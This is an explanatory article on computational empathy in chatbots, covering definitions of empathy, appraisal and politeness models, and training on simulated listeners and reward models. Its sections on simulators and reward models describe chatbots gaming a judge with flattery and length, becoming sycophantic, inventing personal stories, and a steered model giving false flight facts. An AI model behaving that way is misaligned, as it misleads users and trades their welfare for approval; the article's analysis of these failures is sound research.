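# Computational empathy in conversational AI: predicting how words affect a listener, and whether that is empathy

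## What is empathy, and what does "computational empathy" mean?

Computational empathy, or artificial empathy, is the attempt to build computer systems that recognise what a person feels and respond appropriately. Early work concerned robots and animated characters that read faces and voices. Most current interest is in conversational AI, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people now talk to them about their anxieties, quarrels and losses. Researchers disagree about what a system must do to count as empathic, largely because they disagree about what empathy is in people.

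Suppose that a user types: "My dog passed away this morning." Several different abilities could go into a good reply.

State inference is estimating what the listener (the person who will receive the reply) feels or believes now. The owner is probably grieving, but may also feel guilty about having chosen euthanasia, or relieved that a long illness is over. Six words aren't enough to tell, so a sensible estimate leaves several possibilities open.

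Effect prediction is estimating how a particular reply would change what the listener feels or believes. If someone's dog has died, "I'm so sorry. What was your dog like?" will probably affect them differently from "You could always adopt another one." A list of local pet crematoria might seem cold to one owner and be exactly what another needs. Knowing that the owner is sad isn't enough to choose between these replies, so the system also needs some way to predict how the owner would react to each one. Its listener model is whatever in the system carries information about this person and how they would react.

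A system's replies also depend on what it uses its predictions for. Two systems could make identical predictions about the grieving owner and still send different replies, because one selects the reply that leaves the owner best off (perhaps a suggestion to ring a friend) and the other selects the reply most likely to keep the owner typing. Accurate predictions don't determine a system's aim, and a system designed to help can still predict wrongly how its words will affect someone, just as well-meaning people can offer clumsy condolences.

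### The components of empathy in people

Mark Davis, a psychologist at Eckerd College, complains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that everybody has a definition of empathy and nobody agrees. He and his co-authors identify two sources of confusion. In the "jingle fallacy", researchers assume that different things are the same because they share a name, such as when they use "empathy" for both catching someone's panic and feeling compassion for them. In the "jangle fallacy", they give different names to what is essentially one thing.

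Most accounts nonetheless separate three components. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks or feels. Affective empathy is having a feeling that matches another person's and is caused by it. Empathic concern is being moved to want what is good for another person. A friend who hears about the dog might realise how distraught the owner is, feel sad too, and want to drive over with dinner. The three often occur together, but they don't have to. A con artist can recognise grief accurately and want only the griever's money. Someone who shares the sadness too intensely may put off calling the griever.

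*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) reports two kinds of evidence that understanding and feeling are separable. Clinicians have found people who struggle to work out what others know or believe but still respond appropriately to their emotions, and people with the reverse pattern. Neuroscientists have found that cognitive and affective empathy involve different brain networks. Helping is even less closely linked to either. Zaki et al. (2016) write that people who share and understand another's state are often, but not always, compelled to help. Authors use different labels for these abilities, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

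| Component | Schaich Borg and Read | Davis and co-authors | Zaki et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | cognitive empathy | perspective taking | mentalizing |
| Affective empathy | affective empathy | vicarious affect | experience sharing |
| Empathic concern | motivated empathy | sympathy/compassion | prosocial motivation |

The entries in each row match only roughly. For example, Schaich Borg and Read's "affective empathy" covers any feeling linked to another person's experience, whether or not it matches what that person feels. Laypeople make similar distinctions. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described an inner side of empathy, made up of understanding, resonating and caring. They also described an outer side, expressing and helping, which the psychologists' three components leave out.

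Even cognitive empathy is more than one skill. In the Sally–Anne test, a standard task from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the test-taker must track what Sally saw and believes, but not what she feels. In tests of "empathic accuracy", the test-taker names the emotions shown in photographs of faces and does not need to know what anyone believes. Neither test requires the test-taker to feel anything. Developers have built versions of the Sally–Anne task into benchmarks for language models, and a high score on them is evidence about only one part of cognitive empathy.

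In the example of the message about the dog, state inference and effect prediction are both cognitive empathy, and acting for the owner's good corresponds to empathic concern, or at least to its outward result. Nothing in the example corresponds to affective empathy, because a system could in principle do all of it without feeling anything.

### A stricter definition

On some accounts, that absence is disqualifying. De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, hold that there is empathy only if four conditions are met:

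1. the empathiser is in an affective state, that is, feels something;
2. this state is isomorphic to the other person's affective state, that is, has the same form;
3. observing or imagining the other person's state brought it about;
4. the empathiser knows that the other person is the source of it.

Each condition excludes something that people often call empathy. Perspective-taking fails the first, because one can infer from a colleague's behaviour that they are anxious and stay calm. Sympathy fails the second, because one can feel sorry for a jealous friend without feeling jealous. The third excludes matching feelings with a shared cause. If two sisters learn separately that the family dog has died, their grief may match closely, but each is grieving in response to the dog's death, not to the other's grief. Emotional contagion fails the fourth. A baby who cries because other babies are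 crying shares their distress but may not know that it came from them.

De Vignemont and Singer chose the narrow definition because the broad one made claims about empathy hard to test. They wanted to know whether empathy happens automatically, and if the word covers everything from contagion to perspective-taking, a defender of any answer can say that it depends on the level of empathy. They acknowledge that their own definition leaves open how closely the two feelings must match. The match could require only that both feelings are unpleasant, or it could extend to their intensity and components. Most of the brain-imaging studies of pain they reviewed found that observers shared activity in areas tied to pain's unpleasantness rather than its bodily sensation, though one experiment found effects specific to the muscle that observers saw a needle enter.

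They also allow that people sometimes reason about a feeling they can't share. Someone who has never had vertigo, for example, can hardly share the fear of a person looking over a cliff edge, but may reason about it instead. By their definition, a chatbot that infers the owner's grief but has no feelings can only do the same with every user, taking their perspective without empathising. Whether empathy really requires a matching feeling is a separate dispute. But their account links feeling and prediction more closely than the four conditions suggest, because one of the two roles they propose for empathy is to provide information about what other people will do next.

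### Definitions for machines

Engineers have mostly defined computational empathy by what a system does. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe it as the simulation of empathic responses by artificial systems that recognise and respond to emotional states. This definition doesn't specify how the system gets from recognition to response, so a program that detects sadness and always prints the same condolence would seem to qualify.

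Xiao, Kim and Ding (2013), in *An Introduction to Audio and Visual Research and Applications in Marketing*, define artificial empathy as the ability of nonhuman models to predict either a person's internal state or the person's reaction to given stimuli. The internal state may be cognitive, affective or physical, and the model predicts it from signals the person emits, such as facial expression, voice or gesture. The stimuli may be, for example, pictures, music or someone else's voice. The definition doesn't limit reactions to changes of internal state, so a purchase would count too.

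*Audio and Visual Analytics in Marketing and Artificial Empathy* (Lu, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which the same three authors wrote with two others, keeps the division between information that a person emits and information that someone presents to them. Cambridge Judge Business School's summary of that work, *Why businesses need to gain better insights from customers' photos, videos* (2022), uses the term "ex-post inference" for working back from a customer's voice on the phone to whether the customer is happy, and "ex-ante prediction" for working forward from the voice in an advertisement to how a consumer would respond. These correspond closely to state inference and effect prediction.

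To choose between two replies by their effects, a chatbot has to predict how the user would react to each. Even a perfect reading of the user's current mood is only a starting point for comparing those reactions. Predictions of effects are also harder to check than readings of mood. A user can confirm or correct a guess about how they feel, but they can react only to the reply they received, so their reaction to the other one stays unknown.

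The 2013 definition came from marketing, and nothing in it concerns the person's good. The company Affectiva, which more than 1,400 brands have used, infers viewers' emotions from their faces as they watch videos so that brands can improve the videos. Schaich Borg and Read discuss a different kind of system, which answers medical questions and aims to phrase the answers so that patients take in the information, follow relevant advice and feel able to ask again. Both systems rely on a connection between content and reaction, and the definition covers both, even though the advertiser and the medical developer want different reactions for different reasons.

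### From ELIZA to language models

Histories of computational empathy usually start with ELIZA, a program published in 1966 by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by matching key words in a typed sentence and returning the sentence as a question. ELIZA made no estimate of users' feelings, but people still confided in it. Emotion became an explicit engineering goal in the 1990s, when Rosalind Picard set out the field of affective computing in a 1995 paper and a 1997 book of that name. Researchers in this field typically train software to give a face or voice the same emotion label that a human observer would. That label can differ from what the person feels, because people pose and conceal, and observers make mistakes.

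Researchers also built such recognition into robots and on-screen characters. The Sensitive Artificial Listener, which Lim and Yalçin count among the first real-time systems, processed video, audio and speech from the user and gave facial and verbal feedback. Users preferred the full version to a control with expressionless voices and faces. Designers of this period started with a theory of human emotion, built it into the system's architecture, and often added a "behaviour controller" that determined how perception led to expression. Users found it odd when MAX, a game-playing character, cheered for the human who had just beaten it, though a version without emotions irritated them more. *SENSE-7* (2025) describes how some scholars later stopped treating empathy as an inner state to copy into a machine and began to treat it as something that happens between the parties, through behaviour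 that fits the context.

Work on text, meanwhile, turned to learning from examples. EmpatheticDialogues, released in 2019, is a collection of written conversations in which one person describes a situation connected with a given emotion and another replies. It became a common training and test set, but Chen (2026) objects in *Modeling Empathy and Human Conversation Dynamics* that such text-only collections lack tone of voice and often treat empathy as a single label, and that much of the field uses emotion as a stand-in for empathy. A system can match sadness with sad words and show no sign of concern. Today's general-purpose language models take learning from examples much further. They produce fluent, context-sensitive sympathy without anyone having designed a module for it, and any listener model they may have was learned rather than written by an engineer. Lim and Yalçin observe that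 they often lack the control and theoretical grounding of the earlier systems.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous quantity of human writing, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty at each position is −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *x*ₜ is the token that actually came next, so the penalty is smaller when the model gave that token a higher probability. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty.

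Nobody labels the feelings in this text, but it contains many exchanges in which someone shares bad news, gets a reply, and says or shows how they took it. Any pattern in those exchanges helps a model predict the next token, so pretraining gives it material for both state inference and effect prediction. That material mostly shows typical reactions, and this dog owner's may differ. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, argues in an interview with the Association for Psychological Science that the resulting support is "a synthesis of human empathy", which combines many people's responses and smooths out individual mistakes.

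Given the message about the dog, a pretrained model might continue in the owner's voice, as if completing a forum post. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on example conversations in which an assistant replies well. They then typically have it generate replies, score them, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model trained on people's judgements to predict which replies they prefer. Those people's preferences therefore affect how the assistant responds to a grieving user.

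Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. As a model processes a text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation. Activations change with every input, while the model's parameters stay fixed after training. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as the writer's sadness, from the activations. To build this probe, a researcher collects messages from sad and cheerful writers, records the activations that each message produces, and fits a formula such as *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*). Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights that the probe learns, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on messages that were not used to fit it.

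If the probe does well, the activations contain information that separates sad writers from cheerful ones. That information might be shallow, such as the presence of the word "died", and the model might not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of *w*, a direction in activation space, while the model is running and checking whether its replies change. A probe for effect prediction would need different training data, labeled with how the owner feels after reading a particular reply, because the owner's first message doesn't show that.

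## How can a system predict what its words will do to a listener?

A system that chooses its replies by their effects has four jobs. It infers the listener's present state, predicts the state that each candidate reply would lead to, puts a value on each of those states, and sends the reply with the best expected result. The score of a candidate reply *u* is then

score(*u*) = Σ*ₛ* *P*(*s* | *e*) · Σ*ₛ′* *P*(*s′* | *s*, *u*) · *V*(*s′*)

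where *e* is the evidence so far (usually the conversation), *s* is a possible present state and *s′* is a possible state after the reply. The first probability is state inference and the second is effect prediction. *V* is the value the system gives to each outcome, so it expresses the system's aim.

Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning. The system estimates a 70% chance that the dog ran into the road and the owner is simply grieving, and a 30% chance that the owner had the dog put down and feels guilty. Say the reply "I'm so sorry. What was your dog like?" is worth 2 points to a grieving owner and 1 to a guilty one, while "You made the kindest choice you could" is worth 4 points to a guilty owner but −3 to one who made no choice. Weighted by the probabilities, the question scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and the reassurance scores 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 4 = −0.9, so the system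 asks the question. If the owner then mentions the vet's appointment and the chance of guilt rises to 90%, the scores become 1.1 and 3.3, and the system offers the reassurance.

The sum underestimates the value of the question, because the answer will improve the system's next estimate. A more complete calculation would look several turns ahead, but the computation required grows quickly because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each turn.

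I made the points up because the scheme doesn't specify where *P*(*s′* | *s*, *u*) comes from. Some researchers write the prediction step by hand, using a theory of how people react. Others train a neural network and hope it learns such a theory.

### Predicting feelings from appraisals

According to appraisal theory, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed beginning in the 1960s, a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate an event, including whether it helps or hinders something they want, whether they expected it, and who is responsible. Someone who loses a job may be angry if they blame the manager, ashamed if they blame themselves, or relieved if they had wanted to leave.

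A system can break the hard task of predicting how words will make a listener feel into two easier steps. It can estimate what the listener will believe after hearing the words, then how that belief bears on what the listener wants. For example, telling someone who has lost a dog "You could always adopt another one" may hurt because it implies that the dog was replaceable, and the owner wanted other people to see that it wasn't.

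Some psychologists have turned this idea into generative models, which are explicit descriptions of how causes produce effects. In *Affective Cognition* (2015), Desmond Ong, Jamil Zaki and Noah Goodman had people watch a character spin a wheel for cash prizes and judge how the character felt. The judgements depended on the amount won and on how it compared with what the character could expect to win. If a wheel has three equally likely prizes of $10, $20 and $90, the average is $40, so landing on $20 is a disappointment. If the prizes are $2, $8 and $20, the average is $10 and the same $20 is a pleasant surprise. A researcher can also run such a model backwards, from a pleased face to a guess about the prize, so one model can do both state inference and effect prediction.

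Houlihan et al. (2023), in *Emotion Prediction as Computation over a Generative Theory of Mind*, studied a harder case, a television game in which two players secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model infers from a player's choice what the player wanted and what they expected the other player to do. It then predicts the player's emotions by comparing the outcome with those wants and expectations. Two players who win nothing in different games can get different predictions, because one tried to share and the other tried to steal.

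Both models are designed to match observers' judgements of how someone else feels. If people share a mistaken theory of disappointment, a model that fits their judgements well will contain the same mistake. The games also let everyone see the prizes and the rules, whereas a chatbot has to guess from a few sentences what its user wanted and expected.

### Choosing words by what the listener will conclude

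Words mostly affect people by changing what they believe. The Rational Speech Acts framework, which the psychologists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank introduced, models this step. In this framework, a speaker chooses an utterance by working out what a listener would conclude from it, and the listener interprets it by working out why the speaker would have chosen it. To stop the two from reasoning about each other endlessly, the framework starts with an imaginary "literal listener", who takes words at face value and updates their beliefs accordingly.

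The framework originally covered speakers who only want to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, extended it to speakers who also care about the listener's feelings. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how good it was. Leaving out some details, Ann gives each possible utterance *u* the utility

*U*(*u*) = φ · ln *P*(*s* | *u*) + (1 − φ) · E[*V* | *u*]

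Here *s* is the score Ann thinks the poem deserves, and *P*(*s* | *u*) is the probability Bob would give to that score after hearing *u*. The first term rewards informing him. It is 0 if he becomes certain of the true score, and it falls without limit as the probability he gives to that score approaches 0. The second term is the average value to Bob of what he now believes, so it rewards a pleasant belief whether or not it is true. The weight φ runs from 0 (only kindness matters) to 1 (only information matters).

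Suppose the poem deserves 1 on a scale of 0 to 3, and *V* is the score Bob comes to believe. Ann can say "bad", "okay" or "great". The second column of the table gives the probabilities Bob would assign to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 after each word, and the other columns follow from it.

| Ann says | Bob's beliefs (0, 1, 2, 3) | *P*(score is 1) | E[*V*] | *U* at φ = 0.8 | *U* at φ = 0.5 | *U* at φ = 0.2 |
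|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **−0.45** | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| "okay" | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 | −0.58 | **0.35** | 1.28 |
| "great" | 0, 0.05, 0.25, 0.7 | 0.05 | 2.65 | −1.87 | −0.17 | **1.52** |

For instance, "okay" at φ = 0.5 scores 0.5 × ln 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.9 = −0.60 + 0.95 = 0.35. At φ = 0.8 Ann says "bad", at 0.5 she says "okay", and at 0.2 she says "great". She switches from "bad" to "okay" when φ falls below about 0.73, and from "okay" to "great" when it falls below about 0.30.

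Ann's predictions about Bob are the same in all three cases, and only φ changes. We therefore learn little about how well she understands him from hearing her say "great".

In the full model, Ann picks utterance *u* with probability proportional to exp(α · *U*(*u*)), so she sometimes picks one that isn't the best. The higher α is, the more reliably she picks the best one. At φ = 0.5, she would say "okay" about 45% of the time if α is 1 and about 85% if α is 5. The full model also subtracts a small penalty for longer utterances.

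#### When the listener suspects kindness

The simple version doesn't account for real listeners knowing that friends are nice about poems. Yoon and colleagues therefore add a second listener, who infers both the score and the speaker's φ. If Bob is this second listener and hears "amazing", he can't tell whether the poem was good or Ann was being kind, so white lies have much less effect on him. If he hears "terrible", he can be fairly sure that the poem was terrible, since Ann would never say that to be kind.

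They then add a more sophisticated Ann, who plans for this more suspicious Bob and has a third goal, to influence what he concludes about *her*. If she wants to seem both honest and kind, "it wasn't terrible" becomes attractive. It is vague enough to spare Bob's feelings without claiming that the poem was good, which suggests that she cares about both honesty and his feelings.

To test this, 202 online participants read short stories about Ann and Bob. The stories varied the poem's score, which had four possible values, and Ann's goal, which was to be informative, to be kind, or both. Participants chose what Ann would say by combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the poem was poor, they chose more negated phrases, such as "it wasn't terrible", if Ann had both goals than if she had only one. The model with all three goals (information, kindness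 and self-presentation) accounted for 97% of the variance in their choices, compared with 92% without self-presentation and 96% without kindness. These figures are close partly because participants almost never chose some of the phrases, which makes high correlations easy to get. A stricter comparison, which penalises flexible models, favoured the three-goal version by a factor of at least 50,000.

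The fitted weights are a little surprising because, when Ann's goal was to be kind, self-presentation had a higher weight (0.44) than Bob's feelings (0.31). When she had both goals, the weight on Bob's feelings was only 0.11. If the model is right, much of the apparent concern for the listener in this task is concern about what the listener will think of the speaker. But the researchers estimated the weights from the same choices they were using the model to explain, and participants had only eight phrases to choose from, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact numbers.

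Bob was also imaginary, so the experiment provides good evidence about how people choose words when they imagine a listener, but none about whether real poets feel the way the model assumes. The assumption that *V* equals the believed score is certainly too simple, because on the appraisal view a score of 2 should delight a poet who expected 0 and badly disappoint one who expected 3.

### Building look-ahead into a neural network

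Nobody can write out Bob's beliefs for every sentence a chatbot might produce, so developers of neural systems try to have the system learn the prediction step from data. A system could draft several replies, predict the user's reaction to each, and send the one with the best predicted reaction. HappyBot, an early system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used such a predictor, but only during training.

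In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) began with a classifier that labelled messages by sentiment with about 91% accuracy. They used it to label users' messages in existing dialogues, then trained a second network to predict the sentiment of the user's *next* message from the current exchange. Its predictions matched the classifier's labels about 71% of the time. To train the chatbot, they rewarded each reply according to the predicted sentiment of the user's answer, and mixed this with ordinary training on human replies to keep the chatbot's sentences readable. The chatbot needed the predictor only during training.

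The most informative comparison was with a chatbot trained to make its *own* replies sound positive. In one conversation, a user described freezing when their turn came to board a roller coaster. The positive-sounding chatbot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and the look-ahead chatbot replied, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Crowdworkers rated replies to 50 dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5. The look-ahead chatbot averaged 3.33 for empathy, compared with 3.18 for the positive-sounding chatbot and 3.01 for one trained only to copy human replies. The human replies averaged 3.65.

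That is some evidence that predicting the user's reaction helps, though the 0.15 gap over the positive-sounding version is modest. The predictor's measure of a good outcome is also crude. If a grieving owner felt safe enough to write three sad paragraphs about the dog, the reply would count as a failure because the owner's next message was negative.

### Training on a simulated listener

Language models have since made it possible to simulate a listener in more detail. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a team at Tencent had one language model play a person in distress while another tried to help. They call the first model a "sentient agent", but it is an ordinary language model instructed to play a character. Each character has a personality, a backstory, a stated goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent without getting advice.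 A language model also writes, in advance, rules for how the character would react to different kinds of reply.

After each of the helper's replies, the simulator works through a series of questions about how the character would take it. It generates the character's inner thoughts and a new emotion score, then uses both to write the character's next message. The character's final emotion score, out of 100, is the helper's grade. This method is close to appraisal theory because the simulator compares each reply with what the character wants, although it uses a language model instead of an equation to make the comparison.

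Across 100 conversations, a 2025 version of GPT-4o had the highest average score of the 18 models, at 79.9, and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest, at 19.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then led a popular leaderboard of general chatbot quality, came fourth with 62.9.

Zhang and colleagues report that the scores correlate at 0.82 with a questionnaire that therapists use to assess relationships and at 0.79 with ratings of the helper's empathy. But DeepSeek-V3 played the characters, filled in the questionnaire and gave the ratings, so the correlations show that its judgements are consistent with each other but don't show that people would feel the same. Using other models as the simulator gave similar rankings of the helpers (rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94), but those models learned from similar text and may share the same mistakes.

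In a small human check, four annotators read 100 conversations and said whether the character's mood should go up or down. The simulator agreed with each of them 85% of the time on average, and they agreed with each other 79% of the time. So the simulator is good at predicting what onlookers expect, at least for the direction of the change, but none of the annotators was the person in distress.

The same group then used the simulator to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025, *RLVER*). The model talked to simulated users in 500 scenarios for up to ten turns each, and its reward was the user's final emotion score divided by 100. Its average on the benchmark rose from 13.3 to 79.2, about the same as GPT-4o. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user close to despair (a score below 10) fell from 76% to 9%. The model's scores on mathematics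 and instruction-following tests dropped only slightly, and its coding score rose a little.

The best version wrote private reasoning before each reply. The same training without this step reached only 61.7. One plausible explanation is that the reasoning lets the model predict how its words will affect the listener before it replies, as the general scheme requires. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you".

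#### What the simulator gets wrong

However, the listener is itself a model, and the training teaches the chatbot to please that model. DeepSeek-V3 played the listener in both training and testing. When the researchers tested the same chatbot on a more reserved and demanding simulated user, it scored 59.6 instead of 79.2. Some of that drop is expected, because a harder listener should give any chatbot lower scores. In everyday chat, which it hadn't trained on, its score improved from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of GPT-4o's 80.9. The chatbot seems to have learned something general about pleasing simulated listeners, and something more specific to the kind of conversation it had practised.

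It also changed how it tried to help. Praise and what the researchers call "deep empathy" became much more common, while advice stayed rare. They see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. I'm less sure, because their category includes not only restating the user's problem and looking for a hidden intention, but also "self-disclosure", such as the helper telling a story of its own. A chatbot's story about losing its dog would be made up, but the simulator would still reward it if it raised the character's score.

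A simulator's errors matter most when they distort the predicted difference between replies. Making every listener ten points too cheerful leaves the ranking of the replies unchanged, but a simulator that reacts the same way to two replies that would strike a person very differently gives the system no good basis for choosing between them. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* by taking real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and comparing the user's next message with a simulated one. Among real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It tended to object when the chatbot's position was wrong, even if its own character had just argued for that position.

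Other simulators did better. One based on Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it reproduced the effect of a challenge fairly well but was far more argumentative overall. The comparison used conversations that happened to contain a challenge or an endorsement, so the topics and users may have differed too. Huang also didn't test DeepSeek-V3 or characters in distress, so we can't tell from these results how large RLVER's errors are. But the results show that a fluent simulator can get the effect of a reply wrong, so developers need to check each simulator.

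Training can make a simulator's small errors worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the simulator overrates. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that a model may learn to win a simulator's approval instead of succeeding at its task, and proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) gives examples from a related setting, in which a small language model judged the replies. The models in training learned to give very long answers, repeated affirmations and excessive politeness, because the judge scored these highly. When the researchers added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. Such tricks worked less well on a stronger judge.

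Some designers use the simulator's instructions to block the easiest tricks. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) keeps separate scores for anger and trust, and must choose the size of each change: 1 or 2 points for a generic acknowledgement, 3 to 5 for a reply that deals with the user's concern, and 6 to 8 for one that really shifts their position. Under the instructions, one nice line shouldn't calm an angry user much. That sounds right to me, but it is still the designers' theory of how people calm down.

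### Imitating good replies

A third approach skips the prediction step. A model trained on enough good replies may learn to produce them without estimating how a listener would react.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, used this approach to make small models more empathetic. They started with 2,000 situations, each with one reply from a person and four from large language models. People had rated each reply from 1 to 3. The researchers first trained a small model to copy replies with the top rating, then trained it to favour a large model's reply over the person's in pairs where only the large model's had the top rating. After they further improved the examples, other language models chose the small model's replies over its replies from before this training more than 90% of the time. Chen used language models to write an entire training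 set of 106,000 empathetic dialogues in the styles of four schools of therapy.

Imitation can work because the original writers did some of the predicting. Someone who writes a careful letter of condolence has usually thought about how it will affect the reader. A model trained on thousands of such letters can reproduce the results of that thinking without repeating it. The model may still learn to represent the reader's feelings, and researchers can use probes and steering to investigate whether it does.

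Imitation is weakest when the usual reply doesn't suit the listener. An owner who is mostly relieved that the dog has died may get the standard condolence, because that is what usually follows such a message. Imitation also copies the balance between candour and comfort from its examples. The designer of the poem model can change φ from 0.2 to 0.8 and know exactly what has changed. A developer can instruct an imitative model to "be more honest", and it may well comply, but the developer has no equivalent parameter to inspect.

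### The reward model as a listener model

Developers train most chatbots to do more than imitate text, often with a reward model. The reward model's scores predict how people will react to a response, rather than measure its quality.

To build one, developers show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. They then fit a function *r*, which gives each reply a score, so that

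*P*(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))

where σ is the same function as in the probe example. If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *a* is 50%. If *a* scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts *r* to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A high reward therefore means that raters would prefer this reply to the alternatives, and all the alternatives might be poor.

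A reward model predicts how a person would respond to a possible reply in a conversation, so it is a listener model. Ann's listener model predicted "Bob will believe the truth" separately from "Bob will be pleased", and φ then combined them. A reward model combines effect prediction and value into a single score, so developers can't tell from that score whether raters liked a reply because it was accurate or because it was flattering.

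The listener it models is also an average. Suppose that seven in ten raters would send the dog owner "I'm so sorry. What was your dog like?" and three in ten would send a list of local pet crematoria. The fitted difference in score between the two replies is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A chatbot trained to get the highest reward will ask about the dog every time, rather than 70% of the time. It will do so even when the owner needs the list, unless something in the conversation indicates that need.

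Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, found this kind of averaging in RLVER's training setup, which uses a simulated user's emotion as the reward. About a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, but their opening messages are a poor guide to which users these are. The chatbot couldn't reliably tell them apart from the others, so it became more willing to take everyone's side. When Zhang and colleagues told it during training what each user wanted, it mostly gave the reassurance to those who wanted it. More information about the individual therefore helps the system give people what they want, which isn't always good for them.

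Raters are often onlookers, too. In the data that Xie and colleagues used, one person described how their takeaway bag had split and dropped their tacos on the ground. A human replied "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" and added that they understood the frustration. That reply got the lowest rating. GPT-4 got the highest for saying that it was sorry to hear about the tacos and could see why the speaker would be upset. The raters may have been right, but the accident hadn't happened to them, and I can easily imagine preferring the first reply from a friend.

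Even when the rater is the actual user, they usually judge the reply within moments of reading it. If Bob plans to send his poem to a magazine next week, he would rather hear "great" tonight. A month later, after the magazine has rejected it, he may wish Ann had told him about the second verse. Yoon and colleagues note that a version of *V* that accounted for the future could help explain why being informative is often kind. Under such a *V*, "bad" might be the best answer even if Ann cared only about Bob's welfare.

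RLVER accounts for slightly later effects than a rater's comparison of two replies does, but only up to the end of a ten-turn conversation. Developers could ask users a month later whether a conversation had helped, but they would get far fewer answers, and by then many other events would have affected each user. Immediate approval is much easier to collect, so most training uses it, and a chatbot trained on it can learn to please people rather than tell them the truth.

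## Do language models represent the listener's emotions internally?

A chatbot might send a grieving dog owner a good reply because it has estimated how they feel, or because it has learned which sentences usually follow "my dog passed away". The reply can be identical either way, so researchers examine the model's internal activations. They have found that language models carry information about what users feel, and that changing this information changes the models' replies. Nearly all of this work concerns state inference, which is estimating what the listener feels now. Much less evidence addresses effect prediction, which would require a model to represent how the listener will feel after a particular reply.

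### What probing and steering can show

A probe that detects sadness may just be picking up words like "grief" and "lonely". Researchers therefore compare it with a classifier that only counts words. If the probe does better, the model has extracted information that a word count misses, though it may not use that information when it replies.

Steering pushes a model's activations along a direction to test whether that direction can influence its replies. A hard enough push in any direction will change something, so a careful researcher also tries pushes of the same size in random directions. Even a successful test doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody is steering.

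A third method, activation patching, uses only activations that the model itself produced. The researcher copies the activations for one message into the model's processing of another. If the model then responds as though it had read the first message, the copied activations carried whatever determined the response.

| Method | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The activations contain information about the property | Whether the model uses that information |
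| Steering | Pushing along a direction changes the output | Whether the model normally relies on that direction |
| Activation patching | The copied activations help determine the output | Which of the many things they carry mattered |

### Early work on user models

The first probes of this kind tested for stable facts about the user rather than moods. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model now several generations old. They generated thousands of labeled conversations by having language models role-play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained probes on the model's activations at the sentence's last word. The best probes were right 94% to 98%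 of the time on conversations held back from training.

They also trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence. These were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better for steering. When the researchers used them to steer the model towards opposite values of an attribute, such as male and female, GPT-4 correctly identified which answer was which in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 80% to 93% for the first set.

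When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model mentioned both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. How a model represents its listener can evidently affect the facts it gives as well as its tone. The team built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that displays the model's estimates of the user during a conversation and lets the user correct them.

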